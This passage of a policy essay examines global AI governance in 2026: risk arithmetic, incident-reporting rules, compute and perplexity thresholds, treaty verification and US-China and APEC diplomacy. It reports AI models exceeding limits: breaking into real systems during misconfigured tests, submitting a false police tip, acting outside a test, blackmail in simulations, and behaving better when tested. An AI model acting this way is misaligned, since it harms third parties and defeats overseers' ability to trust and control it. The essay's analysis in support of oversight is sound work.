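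An example with invented numbers shows when this is true. Suppose five companies in the world develop frontier AI, and each has a 2 per cent chance every year of releasing a model that causes a disaster. The chance that all five avoid one in a given year is 0.98 to the fifth power, or about 90.4 per cent, so the chance of at least one disaster is about 9.6 per cent. Now suppose strict national laws cut the risk at four of the companies to 0.2 per cent each, but the fifth is in a country without such a law.

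| Invented scenario | Chance of at least one disaster in a year | Over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| All five companies at 2% | 9.6% | 64% |
| Four at 0.2%, one at 2% | 2.8% | 25% |
| All five at 0.2% | 1.0% | 10% |

The fifth company now accounts for about 70 per cent of the remaining risk, up from 20 per cent, so it is the best place to seek further reductions. This supports Carney's call for global governance. But national laws have already achieved about four-fifths of the possible reduction without a treaty or a summit, which supports governments that would rather start with domestic laws.

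The calculation assumes that the companies' risks are independent, so a disaster at one does not change the chance of a disaster at another. But developers copy one another's methods and use much of the same software. If a shared flaw made them fail together, disasters would cluster, and the chance of at least one in a given year would be lower than the table suggests. The example also counts only releases, but a model can do harm before release, as Anthropic's October 2026 report on its own systems suggests.

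Companies also react to one another's releases. Before releasing its Beam model, the American company Reflection tested whether it would give a novice more help than Kimi K3, a Chinese model, in planning how to reconstruct a virus that could be used as a weapon. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) explains that the company wanted to know how much danger Beam would add to what already existed. The trial was small, involved no laboratory work and produced no statistically significant result. The comparison is reasonable for one company, since people could still use Kimi K3 if Reflection withheld Beam. But if every developer reasons this way, the least cautious release becomes the standard for the next one.

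In the example, suppose the four regulated companies respond to the fifth company by each accepting a risk of 1 per cent instead of 0.2. The total yearly risk then rises from 2.8 to 5.9 per cent, which erases nearly half of the reduction the national laws achieved. This is a better argument for global rules than the fifth company's own risk, because it means weak rules in one country can undermine strict rules elsewhere.

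A global agreement could also make things worse. If the fifth company's government would accept only a loose limit of 1 per cent, and the other governments relaxed their laws to match, the total would be 4.9 per cent, compared with the 2.8 per cent that strict laws in four places had achieved. A common limit would have to bring all five companies below about 0.56 per cent to do better. Governments can avoid raising the total by treating an international standard as a minimum and keeping stricter laws at home. They also need a way to check compliance, since the risk won't fall if the fifth company ignores the agreement. On a panel in New Delhi in February 2026, Bengio called for international agreements with ways to verify that countries keep them, according to the summary in Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026).

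Canada has a particular reason to care, because none of the leading developers is Canadian. A strict American law could reduce the risk from several of them, but a Canadian law would barely change the total risk. Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development, described the same position on the New Delhi panel. She said Singapore builds no aircraft but has to care how other countries build and maintain them, because millions of people pass through its airport.

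### Which dangers cross borders

The argument for global rules depends on harm reaching people in countries that did nothing to cause it. The risks Carney named differ a good deal in how far they cross borders.

| Danger | How far it crosses borders | What a country can do alone |
|---|---|---|
| An engineered outbreak | Completely, because travellers carry it | Screen orders for synthetic DNA, watch for new diseases, prepare vaccines |
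| Flaws in shared software | Completely, because every country runs the same code | Fix its own systems quickly |
| A financial panic | Largely, through banks and markets | Supervise how its own banks use AI |
| Foreign propaganda | By design, though it targets particular voters | Expose it and regulate campaign spending |
| Lost jobs | Partly, through outsourced work | Change taxes, benefits and training |
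| Abusive images and manipulative apps | Partly, because foreign services have users everywhere | Regulate the platforms and apps that operate there |

National law is probably enough to address many of the risks in the lower half of the table. Teo told the panel that Singapore had passed a law requiring online services to remove harmful AI-generated images once someone notifies them. Because the law applies to the service that shows the image, the origin of the AI that made it matters less. Canada's pending bill on chatbots would regulate companies in a similar way. Countries have always had different systems of unemployment insurance and would gain little from negotiating a common one, even if job losses are a worldwide problem.

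Elections are also mostly a matter for national law, and Canada's law has an obvious gap. Lin explains that Canadian rules treat online political messages as advertising only if somebody pays, or would normally pay, to place them. A party can therefore run a persuasive chatbot on its own website without the sponsor's notice that an advertisement must carry. Parliament could change this without asking any other government, but it should not expect too much from labels. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* reports an experiment in which political messages written by AI moved support for a policy by almost ten points on a 100-point scale, and telling readers that AI had written them made no significant difference.

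Companies can prevent some harm without any law. In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used its Claude chatbot for worrying biological research. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, notes that the company blocked them voluntarily and that no law would have stopped them otherwise. Such safeguards can work well when a model runs on the company's own computers, where staff can see misuse and close an account.

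Safeguards are much less reliable across the industry. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, almost 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting biological information with potentially dangerous uses, despite the models' safeguards. When a company publishes a model for anyone to download, users can remove its safeguards and run it without monitoring, and the company cannot recall it. A scientist whom Anthropic turns away can try one of these models instead.

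## What monitoring AI and sharing lessons from incidents would take

The account that EconoTimes relayed includes no mechanism for Carney's two starting points, monitoring AI and sharing lessons from incidents. For incidents, governments could build on existing work. The European Union and California have rules on reporting them, the OECD has a common reporting framework, and aviation has decades of practice. Monitoring is less advanced, partly because the leading companies disagree about what to measure.

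### From an incident to a lesson

A reporting scheme first has to define which incidents it covers. Under the EU's AI Act, a "serious incident" occurs when an AI system leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has a narrower category, the "critical safety incident". It covers death or injury after someone steals a model or its developer loses control of it, and harm from a catastrophe, defined as more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls, if this materially raises the risk of such a catastrophe.

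The OECD separates incidents, which cause harm, from hazards, which plausibly could. Aviation authorities also collect reports of near misses, because these are far more common than crashes and often have the same causes. For the most part, the two AI laws apply only after harm has occurred, so they don't cover most of the events engineers could learn from.

AI incidents are difficult to detect, even for the company whose model is at fault. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts, but Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed some. In August, staff gathering transcripts for METR, the testing organisation, found a fourth break-in, which dated from January. The company then widened the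 search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those without finding another case as serious. No regulator is likely to repeat a search of that size, and this one relied on an Anthropic model to judge other Anthropic models. Requiring companies to report incidents would therefore achieve little unless they were also required to search for them.

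Reporting deadlines don't solve this problem because they start when a company learns of an incident, so a company that never searches its records never misses one. The EU allows 15 days, or ten after a death and two after serious disruption of infrastructure. California also allows 15 days, but only 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

The main European duty also applies to few systems so far. It covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and the EU has postponed most of its rules for these systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Since August 2025, developers of the largest general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to fine developers that fail to do so.

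Companies will also withhold information if a report exposes their secrets or gives lawyers evidence against them. The EU obliges officials to protect trade secrets, and California exempts incident reports from its public records law, but neither rule fully removes the legal risk. A safety group sued OpenAI after one of its agents allegedly entered the systems of the AI company Hugging Face (Hutchinson, 2026, *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, ABC News).

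American aviation has dealt with a similar fear since 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send confidential reports to NASA, which does not regulate them and removes their names from the reports. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the regulator normally waives the penalty, though not for crimes or accidents. An AI engineer who reports a mistake could reasonably have the same protection. That protection would be harder to justify for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, which should at least have to compensate the people it harms.

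Then someone has to work out the cause. In all four of the break-ins Anthropic found, the model was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it. The same outside partner had built all four tests, so other developers using that partner's tests would want to check their own connections the same day. In aviation, an independent body would have investigated. The European rules leave the first investigation to the company. SB 53 does not require the state office that receives reports to find the cause, although from 2027 the office must publish an anonymized annual summary.

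Carney's proposal is about the last step, telling other countries, which is also where existing AI rules are weakest. After an air accident, the country where it happened must quickly notify the countries that registered, designed and built the aircraft. EU members tell the European Commission about serious AI incidents, but the Commission does not have to warn Canada or China. California may pass reports to the federal government, which has no duty to send them abroad.

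| Step | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | OECD framework | Aviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Serious harm or disruption | Death, injury, catastrophe, or dangerous deception of the developer | Harm, or a plausible risk of it | Accidents and near misses |
| Who receives reports | National authority or the EU's AI Office | State Office of Emergency Services | Whoever adopts the framework | National authority; in the US, also NASA |
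| Usual deadline | 15 days | 15 days | None | 72 hours under EU rules |
| Who finds the cause | The company first | No outside investigator | Nobody in particular | Independent investigators |
| Who must tell other countries | EU members, through the Commission | Nobody | Nobody | The country where the accident happened |

The OECD's framework, published in February 2025, lists 29 items describing what happened, the harm and the AI system involved. Seven of them are mandatory for anyone using the framework. Governments that used it would at least be counting the same things. But using it is voluntary, and it doesn't provide a way to send reports.

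The OECD separately runs a public incident monitor that collects cases from the news. OECD's *Anthropic Finds Claude AI Can Engage in Deceptive and Harmful Behaviors* (2026), a typical entry, describes simulations in which a Claude model resorted to blackmail and cheating, and notes that no real-world harm occurred. An AI system wrote the summary, and the OECD warns readers not to treat entries as its official view. A monitor based on news reports can show what journalists are covering, but it can't include anything a company has kept quiet.

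### The false tip in Philadelphia

A minor case from 2026 shows how much these schemes leave out. At 11.27 pm on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It falsely claimed to remember someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. According to Hutchinson, its instructions ruled out logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not sending forms.

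The tip went to spam and never reached a detective. The Associated Press's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them, and then found it in the site's records. Anthropic had discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it. The company told the police nine days later, on 7 October, and published its report on 9 October. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

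No existing scheme would have required a report. The EU's high-risk rules had not taken effect and would not have covered a form sent to an American police force. The EU's reporting duty for large general-purpose models applies only to serious harm, and there was none. California's law does not apply because nobody was killed or injured and Claude misled the police rather than its developer. Anthropic could have used the OECD framework to describe the event as a hazard, but it had no obligation to.

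Anthropic gave notice nine days after discovery, so it would also have met the 15-day deadline if one of the laws had applied. Most of the delay the police complained about came before discovery, before any deadline would have started.

No scheme would have told another country about the incident either. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says the company briefed the White House and notified every American agency affected in this and similar cases. Canadian officials could read about it on Anthropic's website. The company withheld the names of organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Withholding them is sensible in a public report, but a foreign government running similar software might need more detail.

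The Philadelphia tip was trivial, and a law that made companies report every mistaken web form submission would overwhelm officials. But California's definition also misses the four break-ins, which were more serious, because they injured nobody. A workable scheme could require quick reports of unauthorised access to real systems and a periodic summary of lesser failures such as the tip. Foreign governments could receive the same summary without anyone having to judge each case urgently.

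Countries already learn from one another when an institute chooses to publish. On 4 August 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute released a report on its tests of Mythos 5, an American model. The institute had asked the model to break into a simulated network, with internet access and without the usual safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute no longer allows internet access by default. A government body disclosed a failure involving both its own test design and a foreign company's product, and every other country could benefit. But the disclosure was voluntary, and the model's developer was in a friendly country.

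A treaty on nuclear accidents shows what a duty to notify other countries might look like. In April 1986 the Soviet Union said nothing publicly about the explosion at Chernobyl until workers at a Swedish power station detected the fallout two days later. Within five months governments had negotiated a convention that obliges a country to notify others if a nuclear accident could cause significant radiation beyond its borders. The United States, China, Russia and Canada all belong to it. An AI treaty could be equally narrow and cover, for example, an AI agent that has copied itself onto foreign computers. By comparison, the signatories of the Paris Call promised to share alerts but agreed only to explore a mechanism for doing so.

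### What a government can observe

Carney's other starting point could mean watching the computers that train AI, the models themselves, or what people do with them. The computers are the easiest to watch because training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips, and a handful of companies make nearly all the advanced ones. The data centres also use a lot of electricity, and satellites can photograph them. Officials can estimate how many operations went into training a model by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and running time.

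Lawmakers like to use training compute as a measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and California's definition of a frontier model starts at 10^26. An Nvidia H100, a common AI processor, can perform about 10^15 operations a second in theory and perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice. At that practical rate, a developer would need roughly 29,000 of them running for 100 days to reach 10^26 operations.

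On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that the company had used less than that to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes him as adding that many models took "considerably less", and cites a clarification that the figure includes the later stages of training. A run of 2 × 10^25 operations would need about 5,800 of the same chips for 100 days, and that many chips would be much easier to hide among a large company's other computers.

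SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident depends largely on whether the model involved is a frontier model. If Kaplan's figures match the law's way of counting training compute, most of the Claude models released that year fall below the frontier threshold, and Anthropic would have no duty under those provisions to report that it had lost control of one. The company would still be subject to the law if it had trained even one model above the threshold. Vladimir Nesov, replying to the forum post, points out that Kaplan's statement covers only most models, so Mythos and Fable, the company's strongest, may have used more compute.

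A computing threshold also becomes less useful as methods improve. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today could be matched with about 1.25 × 10^25 in two years. Legislators could keep lowering the threshold, but it would cover more and more harmless projects. In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed choosing which companies to regulate instead, by criteria such as how much they spend on AI research. This seems clearly better for incident reporting, because a large developer's mistakes matter whichever of its models they involve.

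Test results are closer to what governments want to know because they measure what a model can do. But a test can miss an ability that a more skilled user would bring out. The International AI Safety Report also warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a model may behave better during tests. And a government can test only the models it has access to, while companies use their newest ones internally for months before giving outsiders access.

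Monitoring how people use AI would reveal misuse and unexpected failures, but companies hold the records. A government that read those records would be reading its citizens' private conversations. It could ask companies for statistics instead, but companies have reason to present them favourably, and the statistics would leave out models that people download and run themselves.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers a partial way around this. The company proposes to publish how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well staff oversee AI agents, and how it allocates computing power. It also plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations, give them access comparable to that of its own risk staff, and let them report incidents. Bank examiners have long worked inside large banks in much the same way, but they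 have a legal right to be there, whereas Anthropic could withdraw its invitation.

Yoshua Bengio told a meeting at UN headquarters in September 2026 that monitoring AI remains necessary but cannot be the only defence. *Experts warn about AI safety at UN forum* (2026), a report from The Manila Times, quotes his warning that, if capabilities keep growing and nobody solves alignment, it is "almost certain" that some AIs will get through our defences. They might do so by persuading a person to help rather than by defeating a technical barrier. Governments would still need some form of monitoring to find out how close that danger is.

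### The dispute over perplexity

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits on their models' capabilities until adequate safeguards exist. They suggested measuring these by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, had set out this measure in an essay that month.

A language model reads a passage and assigns a probability to each possible next piece of a word. Researchers take the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the piece that actually came next, then average this over the whole text to get the loss. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and lower is better for both. A model that typically gives the correct piece a probability of one in ten has a loss of about 2.30 and a perplexity of 10. A better model that typically gives it one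 in eight has a loss of about 2.08 and a perplexity of 8.

Perplexity improves when researchers find better training methods, even without more chips, so it avoids the main fault of a compute threshold. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR researcher who was unsure that perplexity was exactly right for pacing AI but thought it much better than computing power alone. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes Pachocki's scheme, in which each company would promise not to cross a limit until it had reached a particular milestone in its ability to understand and monitor AI.

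Kaplan published Anthropic's own figures in reply and said he was eager to work on shared measures, but he objected to basing a limit on perplexity. Companies measure perplexity after the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model practises tasks such as writing code and solving science problems, and developers reward good results. Perplexity misses the effect of this practice, which provides much of a modern model's usefulness. Kaplan also argued that companies could easily game the number and that limiting it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

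The last objection is the most serious. A company that reaches the limit in the first stage can obey the rule and still spend another six months teaching the model to run other AI agents, without changing the model's perplexity score. Pachocki's proposal allows for other measurements alongside perplexity, which helps, but the limit would then depend largely on those measurements.

Governments would also find perplexity hard to use because scores are comparable only if everyone uses the same text, and a model that has already seen the text will score too well. An inspector would need fresh passages in several languages and access to the version of the model from after the first stage of training, which companies rarely release. Perplexity could be useful in a shared report on AI progress, but a treaty could not depend on it alone.

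### Checking an agreement

Sharing figures requires some trust, and a binding limit would require a way to detect cheating. Researchers have worked on this problem for several years, mostly by studying how to monitor computing power. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposed that chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they are training, while the developer keeps a record of the whole training run. Inspectors would visit a random sample of chips, match the saved fingerprints to the record and repeat short parts of the training. A developer who had lied about the run would find it very hard to produce a matching record.

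Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a forbidden project used 5 per cent of a country's chips, 60 random checks would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of them, since 0.95 to the 60th power is about 0.05. But if better methods let the same project run on 0.5 per cent of the chips, the chance would fall to about 26 per cent. Kaplan's statement therefore matters for verification as well as for domestic law. The calculation also assumes that inspectors know where all the chips are, which would be false if some had been smuggled.

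backslashN fears that the statement is very bad news for agreements that rely on counting chips, because dangerous training may soon fit on computers that nobody monitors. Some proposals already allow for this. A draft treaty that MIRI researchers published in November 2025 would ban training above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of California's threshold, and monitor any group of more than 16 H100 chips or their equivalent. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach the limit. The price is a very intrusive inspectorate, since universities and small companies own groups of chips that large.

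Mauricio Baker and colleagues surveyed the wider set of options in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) and described six largely independent approaches, including security features built into chips, separate devices that monitor the chips from outside, and protected channels for whistleblowers. Because the approaches overlap, a country would have to defeat several to cheat safely. But many of the technologies did not exist yet or had not faced serious attempts to break them. The researchers also warned that governments could abuse the technologies.

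Countries can share incident reports before any of this is ready. A government that receives a false or incomplete warning loses some time, but one that stops developing AI while a rival secretly continues may lose much more. So there is a stronger case for starting with incident reports than with monitoring, if monitoring means checking compliance.

### The Financial Stability Board as a model

Carney cited the Financial Stability Board when he suggested a "technology stability" body in September, though reports of his remarks in Shenzhen do not mention it.

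The FSB's rule for the failure of very large banks shows how the board works. After governments rescued banks with public money in 2008, officials from the FSB's members drafted a standard under which shareholders and certain lenders would bear losses first. The members agreed on it by consensus, and the G20's leaders endorsed it in November 2015. The standard called for the biggest banks to hold loss-absorbing funding equal to at least 16 per cent of their risk-weighted assets from 2019 and 18 per cent from 2022. China's banks got six more years for each step. The standard had no legal force until national authorities wrote it into their own rules.

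In the peer review that follows, officials from other members examine how a country has carried out its promises, question its regulators and publish what they find. During Carney's time as chair, the FSB published such reviews of the United States in 2013 and China in 2015. Neither country faced a penalty for a poor result, but both let foreign officials assess their work in public. By November 2026, neither had accepted this kind of review for AI.

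Several features of the format would suit AI. National governments keep the power to make rules, which answers part of Michael Kratsios's objection that global schemes sacrifice self-determination. Countries can move at different speeds. The work is technical enough for officials to continue it when their leaders are quarrelling, and China and the United States already know the format.

But the differences are considerable. A peer review needs a regulator to examine, which many countries lack for AI. Host countries can also refuse a bank a licence to operate in New York or London if its home country supervises it badly, whereas a downloadable model needs no licence to cross a border. The FSB is also slow. It took more than six years from its founding to issue the standard for failing banks, and AI models change several times a year.

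The board also cannot make a government keep its rules strict. The United States loosened supervision of medium-sized banks in 2018 and 2019, and one of them, Silicon Valley Bank, collapsed in March 2023. American officials later named weaker supervision among the causes. A technology board would have even less influence over a government that believed its AI companies were in a race with China.

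The FSB's approach fits incident reporting best. Members could agree on a definition of an incident and a deadline for reporting it, adopt both at home, and review one another's reporting systems after a year. A reviewer could check whether a country has an office that receives reports, how many it has received and whether it has passed on any lessons, all without examining an AI model's inner workings. The FSB is a poor guide for limits on what companies may build, because members would need to know about cheating within weeks and FSB reviews take months.

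### Secrecy and distrust

Companies have a commercial reason to keep quiet. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's perplexity figures gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but thought the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed this. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures within days and said he was "responding in kind". Encouragingly, the exchange shows that one disclosure can prompt another even between fierce rivals. But both companies are American, and each could choose what to reveal.

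The problem is worse between governments, because an incident report can also show how to carry out an attack. Since 2021, China has required companies to tell its industry ministry about software flaws within 48 hours of learning of them. Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso found, in a 2023 report for the Atlantic Council, that the ministry shares these reports with bodies connected to Chinese intelligence. Chinese officials have reason to be suspicious too, because the American National Security Agency kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret and exploited it with a spying tool, until someone leaked the tool and other hackers used it in the WannaCry attack of 2017.

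Each side also doubts the other's motives. When the heads of leading American AI companies called for slower development in September 2026, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman responded that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). A Chinese official could easily suspect that a request to slow down or open a laboratory to inspection is meant to preserve an American lead.

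In computer security, researchers who find a flaw usually give the manufacturer time to fix it before they publish, often 90 days. Governments could likewise warn one another at once that a kind of failure has occurred and hold back the technical details until developers have fixed it. They could also start by sharing reports on downloadable models, which give away less because the models' weights are already public. A neutral body could receive reports and remove the names, as NASA does with reports from American pilots, though Washington and Beijing would first have to agree on which body was neutral. Until then, they could pass on urgent warnings in the bilateral talks they had already agreed to hold.

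A useful warning may need little detail. For example, a warning about Anthropic's faulty security tests could name the company that built them and describe the wrong setting without helping a Chinese laboratory build a better model.

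## What Trump, Xi and APEC did about AI, September to 19 November 2026

The United States and China could exchange such warnings in the bilateral talks they agreed to in late September 2026, about eight weeks before Carney spoke in Shenzhen. Xi Jinping spent three days in Washington, and Donald Trump received him at the White House on 24 September. They agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

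### The Super Intelligence Dialogue

The channel is formally called the US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue. The News International's *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?* (2026) reports that its next session was due by November. China's Ministry of Commerce confirmed that its senior trade negotiators had held their first AI talks with American counterparts that week. The News International names no permanent head of the dialogue, so trade officials seem to have run it, at least at first.

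According to China's official summary of the summit, Xi told Trump that the two countries could continue to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits while working to prevent misuse. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes the outcome as an agreement to improve communication on AI-related risks. Neither account mentions a duty to report incidents.

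Trade negotiators have some advantages for this work because they meet often and have their leaders' confidence. But they are used to making concessions only in return for something else, and a warning about an AI agent that has escaped its operators' control has to be sent before anyone has agreed on what to give in return. The talks could also stall whenever a tariff dispute flares up. An earlier attempt is discouraging, since American and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024 but held no second round before President Biden left office.

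The White House also said that Trump and Xi had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" rather than "artificial intelligence". Chinese officials do not seem to have adopted the new term. A month later, Xinhua's English report of a meeting with China's foreign minister still used "artificial intelligence", and so does the Chinese text of the declaration that APEC's leaders adopted in November.

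The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, while researchers use the term more narrowly. A promise about "super intelligence" could therefore apply to every AI system in use or, in the researchers' sense, to none of them.

### Trump's guardrails and Wang Yi's rules

On 14 September, before the summit, Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Before meeting Xi ten days later, he posted that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is". "That is China's position also," he added. "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" Ghobrial (2026), in *AI arms race takes centre stage*, read the post as opposition to any international framework of safeguards.

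The Department of Justice (DOJ) prosecutes federal crimes. It can charge an American who uses AI to rob a bank, and the prospect of prison may deter others. But prosecutors usually act after the damage is done, have little reach into a Chinese laboratory, and are of limited help to foreign victims. Ghobrial reports that in the same week, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an autonomous OpenAI agent had infiltrated the country's health-care system.

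Two leading American AI developers disagreed with Trump. On 23 September Sam Altman of OpenAI told the UN Security Council that none of the probabilities of catastrophe under debate, even 0.1 per cent, was "remotely acceptable". Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned the council that, without a slowdown, AI might within six to 12 months be able to lead a swarm of agents that could "take over the entire internet".

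Trump's tone then changed. The Washington Examiner reported that on 4 October he announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. In early November Reuters quoted Trump as saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China.

Trump's view of AI's dangers had changed more than his view of regulation. In September he had denied that there was much to guard against, but by November he accepted some protection as long as America kept its lead. That condition is a reason to negotiate with China, because a limit that only American companies observe could help China catch up, while a shared limit need not if each country can check that the other is complying.

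China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, had proposed something similar on 23 October. Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) quotes him as saying that the two countries should "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards". He also said that they had the capability and the responsibility to govern AI well and keep it under human control. This is hard to reconcile with Trump's claim that China also wanted to leave things as they were.

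Wang's remarks were still far from a proposal. He was speaking to two private American citizens, John Thornton of the Asia Society and the columnist Thomas Friedman, who had come to China for a conference on global governance. In Xinhua's report, he names no rule that China would accept and no place to negotiate one. He also presents this as something for China and the United States to begin, which would leave countries such as Canada to comment on a text the two had already drafted.

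### What APEC's members agreed

On 17 November, Chen Xu, who chaired APEC's senior officials, announced an "important consensus" on AI but gave no details (Stan, 2026, *APEC members reached consensus on safe AI use, China's Chen Xu says*). He also said that China wanted an ambitious outcome document from the leaders' meeting.

APEC had already produced two texts on AI. At Gyeongju in 2025, its leaders adopted an AI Initiative for 2026 to 2030. They open it by recognising that AI could "fundamentally reshape economies worldwide", by which they mean more innovation, productivity and competitiveness. Business Recorder noted at the time that the Gyeongju texts did not mention AI regulation.

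The second text, which APEC (2026) announced as a statement on promoting AI development, came from an AI forum that China hosted in Chengdu on 24 July 2026. Safety is more prominent in it than in the first text. According to the text in Guangming Online's *APEC人工智能高级别论坛关于促进亚太地区人工智能发展的声明* (2026), members encouraged AI development that puts safety first, although the Chinese word they used, *anquan*, can also mean security. They encouraged governments to consider policies that both address risks and promote responsible use, and to support open-source models with strong safeguards. They also promised to hold a policy dialogue on AI when APEC's digital economy officials meet.

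The leaders issued their own document on 19 November, according to Xinhua's *2026 APEC Leaders' Shenzhen Outlook* (2026). APEC (2026) lists what appears to be the same text under the more usual name "Leaders' Declaration". The Chinese version in Chuanguan News' *2026年亚太经合组织领导人深圳展望* (2026) has only one passage on the dangers of AI, in which the leaders encourage each economy to respond to risks such as data leaks, online fraud and the malicious use of AI and other emerging technologies.

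The word "deliberate" excludes a lot. The passage covers a criminal who uses a model to write malicious software, but not a model that breaks into a real company during a badly configured test, as Anthropic's did, because nobody intended the break-in.

Apart from that passage, AI appears by name only in the title of the 2025 initiative and in a list of the year's ministerial meetings. Elsewhere the leaders write about "digital and emerging technologies". They may have wanted a broader phrase, or, though this is only a guess, the drafters may have wanted to avoid an argument with the Americans over "super intelligence".

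| Subject | What the leaders did | What has to happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Data leaks, fraud and deliberate misuse of AI | Encouraged each economy to respond | Nothing specific |
| AI Initiative for 2026 to 2030 | Commended it | Existing work continues |
| Responsible use of digital and emerging technologies | Supported it | Nothing specific |
| Cross-border data, data protection and privacy | Promised to keep strengthening cooperation | More talks |
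| Energy supply for these technologies | Supported reliable, affordable supply | Nothing specific |
| Jobs and skills | Adopted a separate statement | A working group carries it out and officials report on progress |

The declaration therefore commits nobody to any specific action on AI safety. Near the beginning, the leaders reaffirm that cooperation in APEC is voluntary and non-binding and that they want the forum to be an incubator for ideas. They also wrote less about safety than the Chengdu forum had in July. The most likely reason is that Trump, who had to approve the text, told the other leaders that day that he opposed robust regulation.

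The statement on jobs has more substance. In it, APEC's leaders promise to support training for workers whose jobs are changing and declare, "We will protect the rights of workers" (APEC, 2026). According to Xinhua's Chinese text, APEC's working group on human resources will carry out the statement, and senior officials will cover progress in an annual report. APEC can therefore arrange follow-up when its members want to, but the declaration includes no equivalent for AI incidents. The jobs statement is also more optimistic about the economy than Carney was. It treats technology as a source of good jobs and does not mention that AI might eliminate any.

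Executives at the APEC CEO Summit released their own document on 18 November, the day Carney spoke there. People's Daily Online's *APEC CEO Summit 2026 releases Shenzhen initiative* (2026) describes it as the first outcome document the summit has issued as an initiative in its 30-year history. The executives called for a more open regional economy and for inclusive growth through technological innovation. Such a document can show what businesses want, but it doesn't bind them or their governments.

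Singh (2026), in *Shenzhen APEC*, credits China with getting all 21 economies to take part and adopt the outcome document, an achievement after the failure at Port Moresby in 2018. Singh's headline describes the summit as a hosting success rather than a breakthrough. That seems right on AI, where Chen's "consensus" was real but had little substance.

### The chip rule of 16 November

Three days before Trump and Xi met, the US Bureau of Industry and Security made cooperation harder by issuing a rule on Chinese companies' use of American AI chips in data centres abroad.

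EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence to send certain advanced computing products to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The rule also limits large-scale use of data centres by companies headquartered in China and in other countries on an American restricted list. Four of the five countries belong to APEC, so their leaders were about to meet Trump. Indonesia, Malaysia and Brazil had also joined WAICO, China's AI organisation, that summer.

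The United States has a serious argument for the rule, because its existing controls achieve little if a Chinese developer can train the same model on the same chips in Malaysia, and the developer's government might then use that model for military purposes. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said that Nvidia's H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence and that few Chinese orders had come in. He took the low number of orders as a sign that China was trying to build its own chip industry, which he thought was "probably many years behind".

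Chinese officials can just as reasonably doubt that Washington wants shared safety rules while it is trying to cut off the computing power their companies need. The rule may also make monitoring harder, because Chinese companies have good reason to hide their computing power if they expect Washington to use anything it learns to close the next loophole.

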